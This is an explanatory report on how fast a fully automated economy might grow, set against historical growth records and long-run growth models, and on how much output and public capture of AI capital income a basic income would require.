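Investors matter even more during an industrial explosion, because GDP also counts new machines and factories. If investors kept spending half of all income on new machines and factories, and production of these grew at Binder's 0.59 a year, they would add about 0.5 × 0.59, or 0.30, to the growth rate of GDP. Even if nothing else grew, GDP would rise by about 34% a year, which is above the threshold for explosive growth. The economists' median forecast of 3.5% growth in 2050 could be right while the output of goods doubled every year only if machines and factories had become a small part of total spending by then.

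## How these rates compare with growth on record

No country has doubled its output every year for a decade, and the world economy has never come close. But some industries have grown that fast, and world growth has sped up enormously since people lived by hunting. Whether these growth rates are a guide to an automated economy depends on what caused them.

### Records for the world, countries and industries

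The figures for the farming and industrial eras come from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), and the average since 1900 comes from Open Philanthropy. The country figures are official statistics from the World Bank, Japan's Cabinet Office, the BEA and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The data on solar capacity come from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), the robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), and the estimates of new AI chips' computing power from Epoch AI. The wartime figure is from Denain and Rivière's study of robot production. The last three rows are rates from Binder's series, including *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*.

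| Episode | Growth over one year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, farming era | 0.08% | about 900 years | Hanson |
| World, industrial era | 4.7% | about 15 years | Hanson |
| World since 1900 | 3% | 23 years | Open Philanthropy |
| Japan, 1956–1973 | 9.1% | 8 years | Cabinet Office |
| China, 2002–2011 | 10.7% | 6.8 years | World Bank |
| United States, 1939–1944 | 14% | 5.3 years | BEA |
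| Guyana, 2019–2024 | 40% | 2.1 years | IMF |
| Industrial robots in use, 2025 | 9% | 8 years | IFR |
| World solar capacity, 2010–2024 | 32% | 2.5 years | IRENA |
| Computing power of new AI chips, since 2024 | 150% | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 180% | 8 months | Denain and Rivière |
| Automated economy, half of net output reinvested | 34% | 28 months | Binder |
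| Automated economy, everything reinvested | 80–160% | 9–14 months | Binder |
| The same, with methods chosen for speed | 170–640% | 4–8 months | *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* |

China's rate is about the fastest that any country has kept up for ten years, leaving aside mineral booms and recoveries from war. An economy that doubled every year would grow seven times as fast as China did and about 23 times as fast as the world economy has since 1900. One that doubled every six months would grow almost 14 times as fast as China did and about 47 times as fast as the world economy has. An automated economy that reinvested half its net output would be closer to growth on record, at three times China's rate and slightly below Guyana's.

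Hanson's 15-year doubling time is his estimate of the pace the industrial era settled into. In his data, output rose 37-fold over the whole twentieth century, which is a doubling every 19 years.

### What produced the fastest growth

Japan and China grew quickly by catching up with richer countries. Their firms could buy or copy machines that those countries had already developed, and millions of people left farms for factories, where they produced far more. Both countries also invested heavily, and China invested about 42% of its GDP in the ten years shown. With a capital-output ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5% a year, the one-sector formula gives growth of 0.42/3 − 0.05, or 9% a year, which is close to China's actual rate.

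The match is loose because estimates of China's capital vary, but it suggests that the formula still works at growth rates well above those of rich countries. Binder's extra growth comes from two steps that no country has tested. Investing all output would raise the result to 28%, and counting only the capital behind production would raise it to 54%. China also had a supply of new factory workers that eventually ran low, and its growth has since fallen by about half.

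American growth during the war came largely from putting idle people and factories to work. Unemployment fell from about 17% in 1939 to about 1% in 1944. GDP then fell by more than a tenth in 1946, after the government stopped buying weapons. An economy can put its idle capacity to work only once, and Binder's rates for round-the-clock production already include a similar one-time gain. The war is better evidence of how quickly a country can change what it makes. Military spending rose from under 2% of American GDP to about 40% in five years, although Binder's planner diverts an even larger share to investment.

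Guyana's output grew more than fivefold in five years because a group led by ExxonMobil began pumping oil off its coast in December 2019. Shipyards in Asia built the floating platforms, so Guyana did not have to produce that capital itself. The rest of its economy grew about 12% a year from 2022 to 2024. According to World Bank figures, Equatorial Guinea's GDP rose about 150% in 1997. That growth also came from oil.

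Aircraft, solar panels and AI chips were all small parts of a large economy. American aircraft makers took aluminium, machine tools and workers from other industries, and carmakers switched to building planes. An industry that makes 1% of output and doubles every nine months would be as large as today's whole economy after five years, so it must slow down well before then unless everything else speeds up. Hanson argues that fast-growing processes almost always slow down, but that very rarely one of them transforms the whole economy, which then grows just as fast.

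The figure for AI chips also overstates how fast chip factories multiply. It measures computing power, which rises when each chip improves as well as when there are more chips. Growth in computing power has slowed too, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since.

Industrial robots are the closest thing in the table to the machines that would replace workers, and their number is growing more slowly than China's economy did. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before. Sales of professional service robots rose 24% to almost 250,000, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. These figures are weak evidence against a robot boom, because today's robots can do few jobs and firms buy only as many as they can use.

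### Hanson's growth modes

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* offers two explanations for why growth became so much faster after the Industrial Revolution. Growth may have accelerated continuously for thousands of years, or a new and faster way of growing may have taken over. Hanson's 1998 paper develops the second idea.

He used 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them by the economic historian Brad De Long. De Long had worked them out from population figures, since most people in the past lived close to subsistence. Hanson then treated history as a series of growth modes, each with a constant doubling time. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

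(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, the two modes of growth add up. The larger a is, the more sudden the switch between them. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry. He suggests that farmers competed with hunters for the same land, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

He fitted the model in two ways, and they fit the past almost equally well:

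| | Four modes, simply added | Three modes, with a estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Doubling time of the newest mode | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| When the newest mode came to dominate | 1903 | 2020 |
| Forecast of growth from 1900 to 2000, using only earlier data (actual: 37-fold) | 35-fold | 22-fold |
| Next doubling time, if a past speed-up repeats | 2.6 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

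Hanson calculated the last row by dividing the newest doubling time by the size of past speed-ups. The version with three modes is based on only three speed-ups, one of which compares the growth of the hunting population with the growth of animal brains over the previous 550 million years. Its range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is therefore much less precise than it looks. The other version, which fits history about as well, gives a range from weeks to years.

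Hanson later gave a doubling time of a week to a month in IEEE Spectrum. That range probably also comes from the 6.3-year figure, since applying his speed-ups to 6.3 years instead of 15 very nearly produces it.

Hanson prefers the version with three modes, though it forecast twentieth-century growth less accurately than the other version. It also implies that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, as the economy moved towards doubling every 6.3 years. According to Open Philanthropy, output only doubled.

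### Roodman's accelerating curve

The other explanation, continuous acceleration, is the subject of a 2020 study by David Roodman for Open Philanthropy. He assumes that a larger economy grows faster:

growth rate = s × Y^B.

Here Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the last, and output eventually becomes infinite. Roodman estimates that B has been about 0.55 since 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

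He also added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention in one century affects all later ones. He then ran the model 10,000 times from a starting output of $1.6 billion, or 4 million people living on $400 a year each. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these runs. When the model starts from 2019, output in the median run reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

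The fit is impressive for such a simple equation, but the errors cluster in a way that random errors would not. Relative to the model's predictions, growth was surprisingly fast in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly slow at every date since 1990. The fitted curve puts world economic growth at about 6% a year in 2019 and almost 9% in 2026, but actual growth has stayed near 3%.

An earlier forecast of this kind has just failed. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, partly as a joke, extended a similar curve for population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

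Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model stops being accurate at some point, since real inventions take time to spread. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, output rose sharply and then collapsed. He concludes that economies tend to be unstable over the long run, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another growth explosion. These conclusions are easier to defend than a forecast for 2047 because they claim much less.

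### How reliable the old figures are

Both models depend on very scarce data. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds that only two attempts to estimate long-run world output, De Long's and the Maddison Project's, come close to best practice. Both estimates rely on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for early population figures.

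Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, shows how little evidence supports the population estimates in McEvedy and Jones's atlas. The atlas gives populations for Burma back to 400 BCE, but the only records it cites are a count of houses in 1783 and censuses from 1871 onwards. It gives 35% of countries exactly the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for the year 1 by arguing that it fitted a smooth exponential curve. A growth curve fitted to these figures will therefore partly reflect their assumptions.

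In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked for evidence of continuous acceleration in several datasets, including archaeological ones, and found very little. When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700, the exponent was between −0.2 and 0.5, which is consistent even with steady exponential growth. He thinks a single change around the Industrial Revolution explains the data at least as well as continuous acceleration does.

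The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* that growth must have sped up earlier if the standard figures are even roughly right. If output grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, but the standard population figures rise only about 40-fold over that period. He accepts that this depends on the guess for output in the year 1. If that guess is too low and output only doubled by 1500, the same rate gives 100-fold growth over the earlier period, and errors in the data could explain the remaining gap.

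Christiano also points out that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same pattern. Neither can rule out the other's account, but which one is right may not matter much for an automated economy. On either account, growth has become far faster at least once, for reasons few people at the time could have foreseen. That is a good reason not to dismiss another speed-up as absurd, but it isn't enough to estimate how quickly an automated economy would double in size.

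### A century and a half of steady growth

The opposite approach is to assume that recent growth rates will continue. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, while electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers came into use. Davidson finds no sign of acceleration since 1900. World growth rose between 1900 and 1960, but mainly because poorer countries were catching up. Growth in the richest countries has slowed over the past 20 years.

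These data are far better than those for the ancient world, and they cover several technologies that people expected to transform growth. An economist who had ignored every such prediction since 1900 would have forecast growth well, so it is reasonable to demand strong evidence before making an exception for AI.

But the period of steady growth is short when measured in doublings. World output has doubled only five or six times since 1900, and it doubled seven times in the whole farming era, according to IEEE Spectrum. A forecaster in 1700 who extrapolated from thousands of years of slow growth would have been badly wrong within two centuries. Open Philanthropy reports that growth also seems to have slowed for about a thousand years after the year 1 before picking up again.

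Growth has risen by about 3 percentage points since ancient times, and reaching 30% a year would take another 27. People sometimes cite a past hundredfold rise in growth as a precedent for another tenfold rise. That argument is weak because the hundredfold figure depends almost entirely on how close to zero ancient growth was, which nobody knows.

The more important weakness of the steady record is that labor was scarce throughout it. Electric motors and computers made workers more productive, but every factory still needed some. The past 150 years are a good guide to future growth if machines keep leaving a few essential tasks to people, as Jones and Tonetti expect, but a poor one if machines can be built to do those tasks too.

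### Britain's escape from land

The closest precedent for removing a scarce input is the Industrial Revolution. Before it, almost everything depended on land, which supplied food, firewood, fodder for horses and wool. When the population rose, each family had less land and wages fell.

Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2025) traced the start of productivity growth in England. Until about 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, which suggests that productivity was not growing. Between 1750 and 1800 the population grew by about 45%, which in medieval times would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but wages held steady. They then rose more in the first 60 years of the nineteenth century than in the previous 200 years. Land rents stayed almost flat, though more people and more capital should have made land much more valuable.

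The most likely explanation is that the economy needed less land for each unit of output. Coal mines take up very little land, and steam engines could do work that had required horses and their pasture. Open Philanthropy describes a model of such a switch by the economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott. In their model, firms use land-intensive methods until technology is good enough to make other methods profitable, and growth then speeds up.

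Full automation would do the same for labour. The parallel supports the basic mechanism, in which an economy can grow slowly for centuries because one input is fixed, then much faster once firms can replace that input with something they can produce. The change could not be foreseen from past growth rates.

The parallel is weaker on speed. Coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, so the new technology arrived after two centuries of slower growth. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, whose account is summarised in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, expanding trade had raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal together made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines. British output doubled about once a century in the early 1700s and about every 35 years in the 1800s, roughly a threefold speed-up. A yearly doubling would be a speed-up of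 more than 20 times.

Labour is also harder to replace than land was. Land had a few main uses, and coal took over two of the largest, whereas people do thousands of different jobs. Britain also still needed farmland, and increasingly met that need by importing grain and cotton grown abroad, but the world as a whole could not import any workers it still needed.

If the economy were already becoming less dependent on labour, wages should be falling as a share of income, much as land rents did. That share has not fallen much so far in the 2020s. The wage share across the whole AI supply chain, from chip design to power stations, would be more revealing, but nobody seems to have measured it carefully.

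After Britain's escape, growth depended on the next scarce input, labour. If labour were no longer scarce, growth would depend on how fast machines, power stations and chip factories could be copied. The British record has no information on that, so the case for a doubling time of about a year still rests on Binder's input-output tables.

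## How large output must be to pay a basic income

The world could already pay everyone an income at the World Bank's extreme poverty line for about 5% of its output. Giving everyone what a typical American lives on would cost about a third more than the world now produces. How much growth a basic income needs depends on the size of the payment and the share of output a society is willing to pay out.

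### The required-output formula

Suppose that each of N people receives a payment b every year, so the total cost is bN. If a share τ of output Y goes to these payments, the money available is τY. (In the formula for construction delays, τ was a length of time.) Setting the two equal and dividing by τ gives the output required:

Y = bN/τ.

Paying $10,000 a year to 100 million people costs $1 trillion. A country needs an output of $10 trillion to fund this if it pays out a tenth of its output, or $5 trillion if it pays out a fifth.

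The share of output paid out as a basic income cannot be very large in a fast-growing economy. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Net national product*, American output after replacing worn-out capital was $26.0 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2025, or about five-sixths of GDP. If half of that went into new machines, about 42% of GDP would remain for the basic income and everything else, including schools, hospitals, armies and the machine owners' own consumption. Paying out 30% of output would therefore be ambitious, and 10% is a more cautious assumption.

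### Three payments, at home and worldwide

The lowest payment considered here is $3.00 a day, the extreme poverty line in the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025). This is the rounded median of the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries, which typically cover basic food, clothing and shelter. It is in 2021 prices, and American prices have risen by about a fifth since then, so it comes to about $1,300 a year in 2025 prices.

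The next amount is the American poverty line for a person living alone, which is $15,960 a year in Florida EDR's *2026 HHS Poverty Guidelines*. The highest is a typical American income. Median household income was $87,460 in 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). That is about $35,000 for each of the roughly 2.5 people in an average household. Paying the full $87,460 to every person would take almost all of American GDP.

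American GDP was $30.8 trillion in 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*. The population was about 338 million, judging by the census figures in *U.S. Median Household Income Hits Record $87,460 as Child Poverty Falls* (2026), so output was about $91,000 per person. Statistics Times' *Gross World Product per capita* puts world output at $25,955 per person, based on IMF projections for 2025. With about 8.1 billion people, that comes to $210 trillion in total.

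| Recipients | Yearly payment per person | Cost as a share of 2025 output | Output required if τ = 0.1 | Output required if τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans | $1,300 (extreme poverty line) | 1.4% | $4.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| All Americans | $15,960 (US poverty line) | 18% | $54 trillion | $18 trillion |
| All Americans | $35,000 (US median) | 38% | $118 trillion | $39 trillion |
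| Everyone in the world | $1,300 (extreme poverty line) | 5% | $105 trillion | $35 trillion |
| Everyone in the world | $15,960 (US poverty line) | 61% | $1,290 trillion | $430 trillion |
| Everyone in the world | $35,000 (US median) | 135% | $2,840 trillion | $945 trillion |

The world figures are in international dollars, each of which buys as much in any country as a dollar buys in the United States. Statisticians convert local currencies into international dollars using purchasing power parities, which compare the prices of the same goods in different countries. At market exchange rates, world output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. That total is smaller than the one in international dollars because rents, haircuts and other local services are cheap in poor countries. Dividing payments in international dollars by the market-rate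 total would make a worldwide income at the American poverty line appear to cost 109% of world output instead of 61%.

### What today's output could already fund

Today, 10% of world output is enough to pay everyone in the world an income at the extreme poverty line, and 18% of US GDP is enough to pay every American an income at the US poverty line. The other payments need growth or a larger share of output.

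The American figure depends a lot on how the payment treats families. A family of four counts as poor if its income is below $33,000, but four payments of $15,960 would give it almost $64,000. If each person received a quarter of the family's poverty line, or $8,250, the cost would fall to 9% of GDP, but someone living alone would get only about half what they need to escape poverty.

The worldwide payments would also require rich countries to pay for poor ones, which they have never done on anything like this scale. The lowest payment would still leave many people poor by their own country's standards. The World Bank's poverty line for upper-middle-income countries is $8.30 a day, and about 3.8 billion people worldwide lived below it in 2022. A payment at that level would cost about 14% of world output.

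### Converting the gap into years

If today's output is Y₀, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(bN/(τY₀)).

Paying everyone in the world an income at the American poverty line from 10% of output would require output to rise about 6.1-fold, which takes 2.6 doublings. The last column below counts time from the arrival of full automation, assuming that the first doubling takes four years, about as long as Binder estimates for electricity, and that each later doubling takes one year.

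| Payment and recipients | Share paid out (τ) | Doublings needed | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years with a slow first doubling, then one a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US poverty line, all Americans | 0.1 | 0.8 | 19 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| US median, all Americans | 0.3 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| US median, all Americans | 0.1 | 1.9 | 46 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| US poverty line, everyone | 0.3 | 1.0 | 24 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
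| US poverty line, everyone | 0.1 | 2.6 | 61 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| US median, everyone | 0.3 | 2.2 | 51 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| US median, everyone | 0.1 | 3.8 | 88 | 9.9 | 6.8 |

Tripling the share of output paid out as a basic income reduces the growth needed by about 1.6 doublings. At 3% growth a year, those doublings would take 37 years, so sharing more of what the economy already makes would help people much sooner than waiting for growth. Once output doubles every year, they would take only about 19 months.

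The column for 3% growth is optimistic, since American output grew by 2.1% in 2025. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports an annual growth rate of 4.3% for that quarter, but one quarter is weak evidence of growth over the next few decades. The calculation also assumes a constant population. If the number of recipients grew by 1% a year, the 88 years in the last row would become about 130.

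The last column is also optimistic, because an economy that doubles every year reinvests nearly everything and cannot also pay out 10% or 30% of its output. It would have to build machines first and start paying later. If it reinvested half its net output throughout, later doublings would take 20 to 28 months, and the time in the last row would be about nine to ten years instead of seven.

Delaying payouts makes much larger ones possible later, though. Suppose two economies of the same size could each grow at 0.59 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests half its net output and the other 80%. At first the second economy has only two-fifths as much left to pay out as the first. It catches up after a little over five years, and after ten years it has 2.3 times as much. But people who have lost their jobs need an income in the meantime.

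All these times also assume that the payment keeps the same purchasing power, but people's idea of a decent minimum rises as they get richer. When the World Bank raised its poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, part of the increase reflected inflation, but the line also rose substantially in real terms (Our World in Data, 2025). If a country set its basic income at a fixed fraction of average income, the payment would take the same share of output however much the economy grew.

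### Tenfold output for a wealthy American's life

Binder estimates that physical output would have to rise more than tenfold for everyone to live like a wealthy American. That is at least 3.3 doublings, which would take 78 years at 3% growth or about nine years at 30%. If the first doubling were slow and each later one took a year, the rise would take a little over six years. Binder writes that this standard of living would be possible within a decade or so of full automation.

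The estimate is plausible as an order of magnitude. Output per person in the United States is about 3.5 times the world average, so ten times today's world output would give everyone almost three times what the average American now produces. That seems about right for a wealthy American. But this check uses GDP, which includes a lot of services, and Binder means physical goods.

A tenfold increase in world output would not by itself make a basic income generous. If the world paid out a tenth of that output equally, each person would receive about $26,000 a year, which equals today's world output per person and is about three-quarters of the median American income. The economy could produce enough for everyone to live like a wealthy American while most people lived on much less.

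### Machines that make machines do not feed anyone

The formula counts every dollar of output as something a recipient could buy. In the fastest-growing economy, nearly all output goes into building more factories. A government could tax the factories' owners and send the money to households, but nearly all the output would still be capital goods, such as machine tools, that households cannot consume.

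Somebody therefore also has to build farms, clothing factories and homes. Automated builders could do this fairly quickly once there were enough of them. But some consumer goods need much more capital than others, and housing needs the most. A $300,000 house that would rent for $18,000 a year takes almost 17 years to provide housing worth its price, while factories in Binder's fastest-growing mix reproduce themselves in one to two years. Automation would make the house cheaper to build, but building better homes for everyone would still slow growth.

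The first few years look the most difficult, because Binder expects the investment boom to raise the prices of physical goods before they fall. A basic income could raise them further, because people with little money spend more of each extra dollar than the owners of capital do. At the spending rates in Imas's island example, moving $100 from owners to workers adds $70 to spending. The extra spending helps if shops have unsold goods, but it mostly raises prices if factories are already busy making robots.

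### What a fixed payment buys

Suppose someone receives $16,000 a year and spends 40% of it on manufactured goods, 30% on housing and 30% on services that people provide, such as childcare. The price changes in this example are invented. During the early build-out, goods become 25% more expensive. Once automated factories are common, goods cost 90% less than today, but housing and these services cost twice as much.

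| Cost of buying the same things | Today | Early build-out | After widespread automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | $6,400 | $8,000 | $640 |
| Housing | $4,800 | $4,800 | $9,600 |
| Human services | $4,800 | $4,800 | $9,600 |
| Total | $16,000 | $17,600 | $19,840 |

In the last column, goods are almost free, but the payment no longer covers everything it used to. With goods 90% cheaper, the recipient can still afford the same things only if the prices of housing and services rise by no more than 60%.

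The example probably overstates the loss. People would buy more of the cheap goods and fewer of the expensive services. Binder points out that robots could also cook, clean and drive. Some care would stay expensive only because people preferred a human to provide it.

Housing is harder to predict. Robots could make buildings cheap, but not land in a good location. However, much of the demand for land in expensive cities comes from people who need to live near their jobs. Without jobs, many of them could move somewhere cheaper, which would help people on a basic income more than even cheaper televisions would.

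Raising the payment in line with consumer prices would protect recipients on average, but those who spent an unusually large share of their income on rent would still fall behind. It would also make the cost of the payment depend on rents, so the required output in the formula could keep rising even while factories doubled every year. For the reasons given earlier, GDP could grow much more slowly than physical output, so a dozen doublings of steel production might fund far less than a dozen doublings of GDP.

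### Gross and net cost

Everything above uses the gross cost, the total of all the payments. This is more than the amount redistributed from some people to others, because many recipients also pay the taxes that fund the payments. If a government gave every American $10,000 and then taxed every American $10,000, the gross cost would be about $3.4 trillion, but nobody would be richer or poorer.

The net cost is the amount that moves from people who lose overall to people who gain. Suppose three people earn nothing, $40,000 and $140,000, and a flat tax funds a $16,000 payment to each of them. The payments cost $48,000, so the tax rate has to be 26.7%.

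| Earnings | Tax | Basic income | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $16,000 | +$16,000 |
| $40,000 | $10,667 | $16,000 | +$5,333 |
| $140,000 | $37,333 | $16,000 | −$21,333 |

The net cost is $21,333, less than half the gross cost. A guaranteed minimum income, which tops up earnings to $16,000, would cost only $16,000. But it would take away a dollar of support for each dollar earned, so the first person would gain nothing from a job that paid $10,000.

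The difference between paying everyone and paying only the poor is much larger worldwide. About 838 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's population, lived in extreme poverty in 2022. Even if they had no income at all, paying only them $1,300 a year each would cost about 0.5% of world output, compared with 5% for paying everyone.

Taxes and payments move purchasing power from one person to another. Society as a whole loses the work or investment that the taxes discourage, and neither the gross nor the net cost measures that loss. In a fully automated economy, discouraging work would hardly matter, but discouraging investment would matter a great deal because it would slow growth.

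Automation would also bring the net cost closer to the gross cost. If machines replaced the first two people in the example and all $180,000 of income went to the third, that person would pay $48,000 in tax and get $16,000 back, so the net cost would rise from $21,333 to $32,000. A guaranteed minimum income would also cost $32,000, so limiting payments to people without other income would no longer save money. With a thousand people and a single owner, the owner's net cost would be almost equal to the gross cost.

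A Swiss proposal shows how large this effect could be. In 2016, voters rejected a basic income that its supporters wanted to set at 2,500 francs a month for adults and 625 for children. The Swiss government put the gross cost at 208 billion francs a year, about 30% of GDP. It calculated that deducting up to 2,500 francs a month from people's earnings could raise 128 billion. Another 55 billion could come from benefits the payment would replace, which left 25 billion to find elsewhere. If nobody had earnings, the 128 billion would disappear and the gap would grow to 153 billion.

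## How the income of automated capital could reach people

Automated factories would earn money for their owners, and most people own very little capital. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, quotes official figures showing that in 2024 the highest-income fifth of American households averaged about $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and other property income, and the middle fifth about $1,300. Output, however large, would fund a basic income only if someone collected part of the income from the machines.

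### How productive AI would have to be

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has tried to calculate when that income would be large enough. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, uses a version of the task model. Machines do a fixed share α of all tasks, people do the rest, and no new tasks appear. Output is

Y = A × [(γα)^(1/σ) × K^r + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

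As before, A is technology, K is capital, L is labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The new symbol, γ, is how productive AI is at automated tasks, relative to automation before AI.

If capital earns what it adds to output, its share of all income is

R = R₁ × γ^(1/σ), where R₁ = α^(1/σ) × (Aκ)^r.

R₁ is capital's share when γ is 1, and κ is the capital-output ratio. Nayebi calls the income of automated capital AI rents. Running the AI uses up a share c of these rents. The government then collects a share Θ of what is left, through taxes, ownership or fees. Θ is the public capture rate. If AI rents are a share R of GDP, the government's revenue is a share Θ(1 − c)R of GDP.

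If the payments cost B in total, revenue covers them once Θ(1 − c)R equals B/Y. Solving for γ gives the threshold:

γ* = [(B/Y) / (Θ × (1 − c) × R₁)]^σ.

Nayebi uses these values for the United States:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B/Y | Cost of paying every adult $12,000 a year, as a share of GDP | 0.11 |
| Θ | Public capture rate, based on the effective federal corporate tax rate | 0.145 |
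| c | Share of AI income spent on running AI | 0.60 |
| α | Share of tasks that machines do | 0.42 |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.66 |
| κ | Capital-output ratio | 3.3 |
| A | Technology, with 2017 as 1 | 1.07 |

With these numbers R₁ is 0.141, so

γ* = [0.11 / (0.145 × 0.40 × 0.141)]^0.66 = 13.5^0.66 = 5.6.

To fund the basic income, AI would have to make machines 5.6 times as productive at their tasks as they were before AI. This threshold would be 4.8 if running AI took half of AI's income, and 7.6 if it took three-quarters. A smaller payment costing 5% of GDP would lower the threshold from 5.6 to 3.3.

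The public capture rate matters most, because a government can change it. The last column below shows how much AI would have to earn in each case:

| Public capture rate | AI productivity needed | AI income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (federal corporate tax in the United Arab Emirates) | 7.7 times | 306% |
| 14.5% (United States) | 5.6 times | 190% |
| 22% (Norway's business tax) | 4.2 times | 125% |
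| 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| 50% | 2.5 times | 55% |
| 100% (full nationalisation) | 1.6 times | 28% |

Nayebi concludes that raising the capture rate to about a third could substitute for a lot of progress in AI, and that raising it further helps less. Each doubling of the rate cuts the threshold by 37%, but doubling it from 15% to 30% takes 15 percentage points, while doubling it from 50% to 100% takes 50.

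Market concentration also lowers the threshold, because companies with few competitors can charge more and the government can tax the extra profit. If a 1% rise in price cuts sales by 1%, as Nayebi assumes, his formula gives a threshold of 5.4 with ten equal companies, 4.5 with two and 3.4 with a monopoly. He doesn't recommend monopoly, which would leave customers and governments dependent on one supplier. The monopoly figure also isn't credible, because it requires the company's extra profit to equal all of GDP.

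Nayebi's earlier summary, *An AI capability threshold for funding a UBI*, gave roughly the same threshold and estimated that AI capability would pass it around 2028 if capability doubled every year, or around 2052 if it doubled every ten years. The latest version of the paper omits these dates. The summary also described 33% as Scandinavian-style capture, but the latest version uses 20.6% for Sweden and 22% for Norway.

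### Problems with the threshold

Nayebi's central result for the United States is impossible because it requires AI to earn 190% of GDP, and no kind of income can be larger than GDP. Even if AI's owners received all of GDP, a government with today's capture rate of 14.5% would collect that share of the two-fifths left after costs. This would raise 5.8% of GDP, about half of what the payments cost. On Nayebi's own figures, the government would have to capture at least 27.5%, and below that level better AI can't substitute for higher capture. This strengthens his case for raising the capture rate.

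The way γ enters the production function is a more basic problem. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so raising γ lowers output. With the same capital and workers, raising γ from 1 to 3.2 would cut output by almost two-thirds. Nayebi chose this form because the usual one, which multiplies capital by γ, would make capability matter less when tasks are hard to substitute. But in the usual form, better machines reduce capital's share of income, as happened with computers. Capital's share rises instead when machines take over more tasks, but Nayebi holds the range of tasks they do fixed. His thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how capable AI must become.

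The budget equation is still useful without γ. Under full automation, nearly all income would go to capital, so R would be close to 1. The 60% for running costs, which Nayebi bases on estimates of OpenAI's finances, would also shrink for the economy as a whole. An AI company's spending on chips and electricity is income for chipmakers and power companies, and the government can tax them too. If all capital income were taxable, a payment costing 11% of GDP would need a capture rate of about 11%.

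*The MOSAIC Model for Universal High Income* (2026), published by BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, estimates that capturing about a quarter of the gains from AI would fund a lower-middle-class income floor, even with very high unemployment. That is close to the minimum of 27.5%, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure because the two estimates use different definitions of the gains.

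### What payments cost in growth

Collecting money from the owners of machines slows growth only if people consume output that would otherwise have become new machines. Suppose an economy could grow at 0.59 a year by reinvesting all its net output. If the government taxes a fifth of that output and people spend it on consumption, growth falls to 0.8 × 0.59, or 0.47, and the doubling time rises from 14 months to about 18. If the owners would have consumed that fifth themselves, growth would have been 0.47 even without the tax.

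Taxes may also change what owners choose to do. *The AI Layoff Trap* finds that a proportional tax on profits does not affect how much firms automate, because a firm that keeps 80% of every profit still prefers whichever choice earns most. But that model does not include investment over time. A 20% tax on returns would lower owners' return from 59% to 47%, and under the Ramsey rule they would save less. In the earlier example, growth would fall from 0.33 to 0.25 a year, and the doubling time would rise from 2.1 years to 2.8.

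A smaller share of a faster-growing economy eventually pays more than a larger share of a slower one. If an economy pays out a share p of its net output and reinvests the rest, it grows at λ(1 − p), where λ is the maximum growth rate. Its payments after t years are proportional to

p × e^(λ(1 − p)t).

Setting this equal for a smaller share p₁ and a larger share p₂ gives the time at which the smaller one catches up:

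t = ln(p₂/p₁) / (λ × (p₂ − p₁)).

With λ at 0.59, the times are:

| Smaller share | Larger share | Years until the smaller share pays more each year | Years until it has paid more in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23.5 | 25.3 |
| 10% | 20% | 11.7 | 13.7 |
| 10% | 40% | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 40% | 5.9 | 8.0 |

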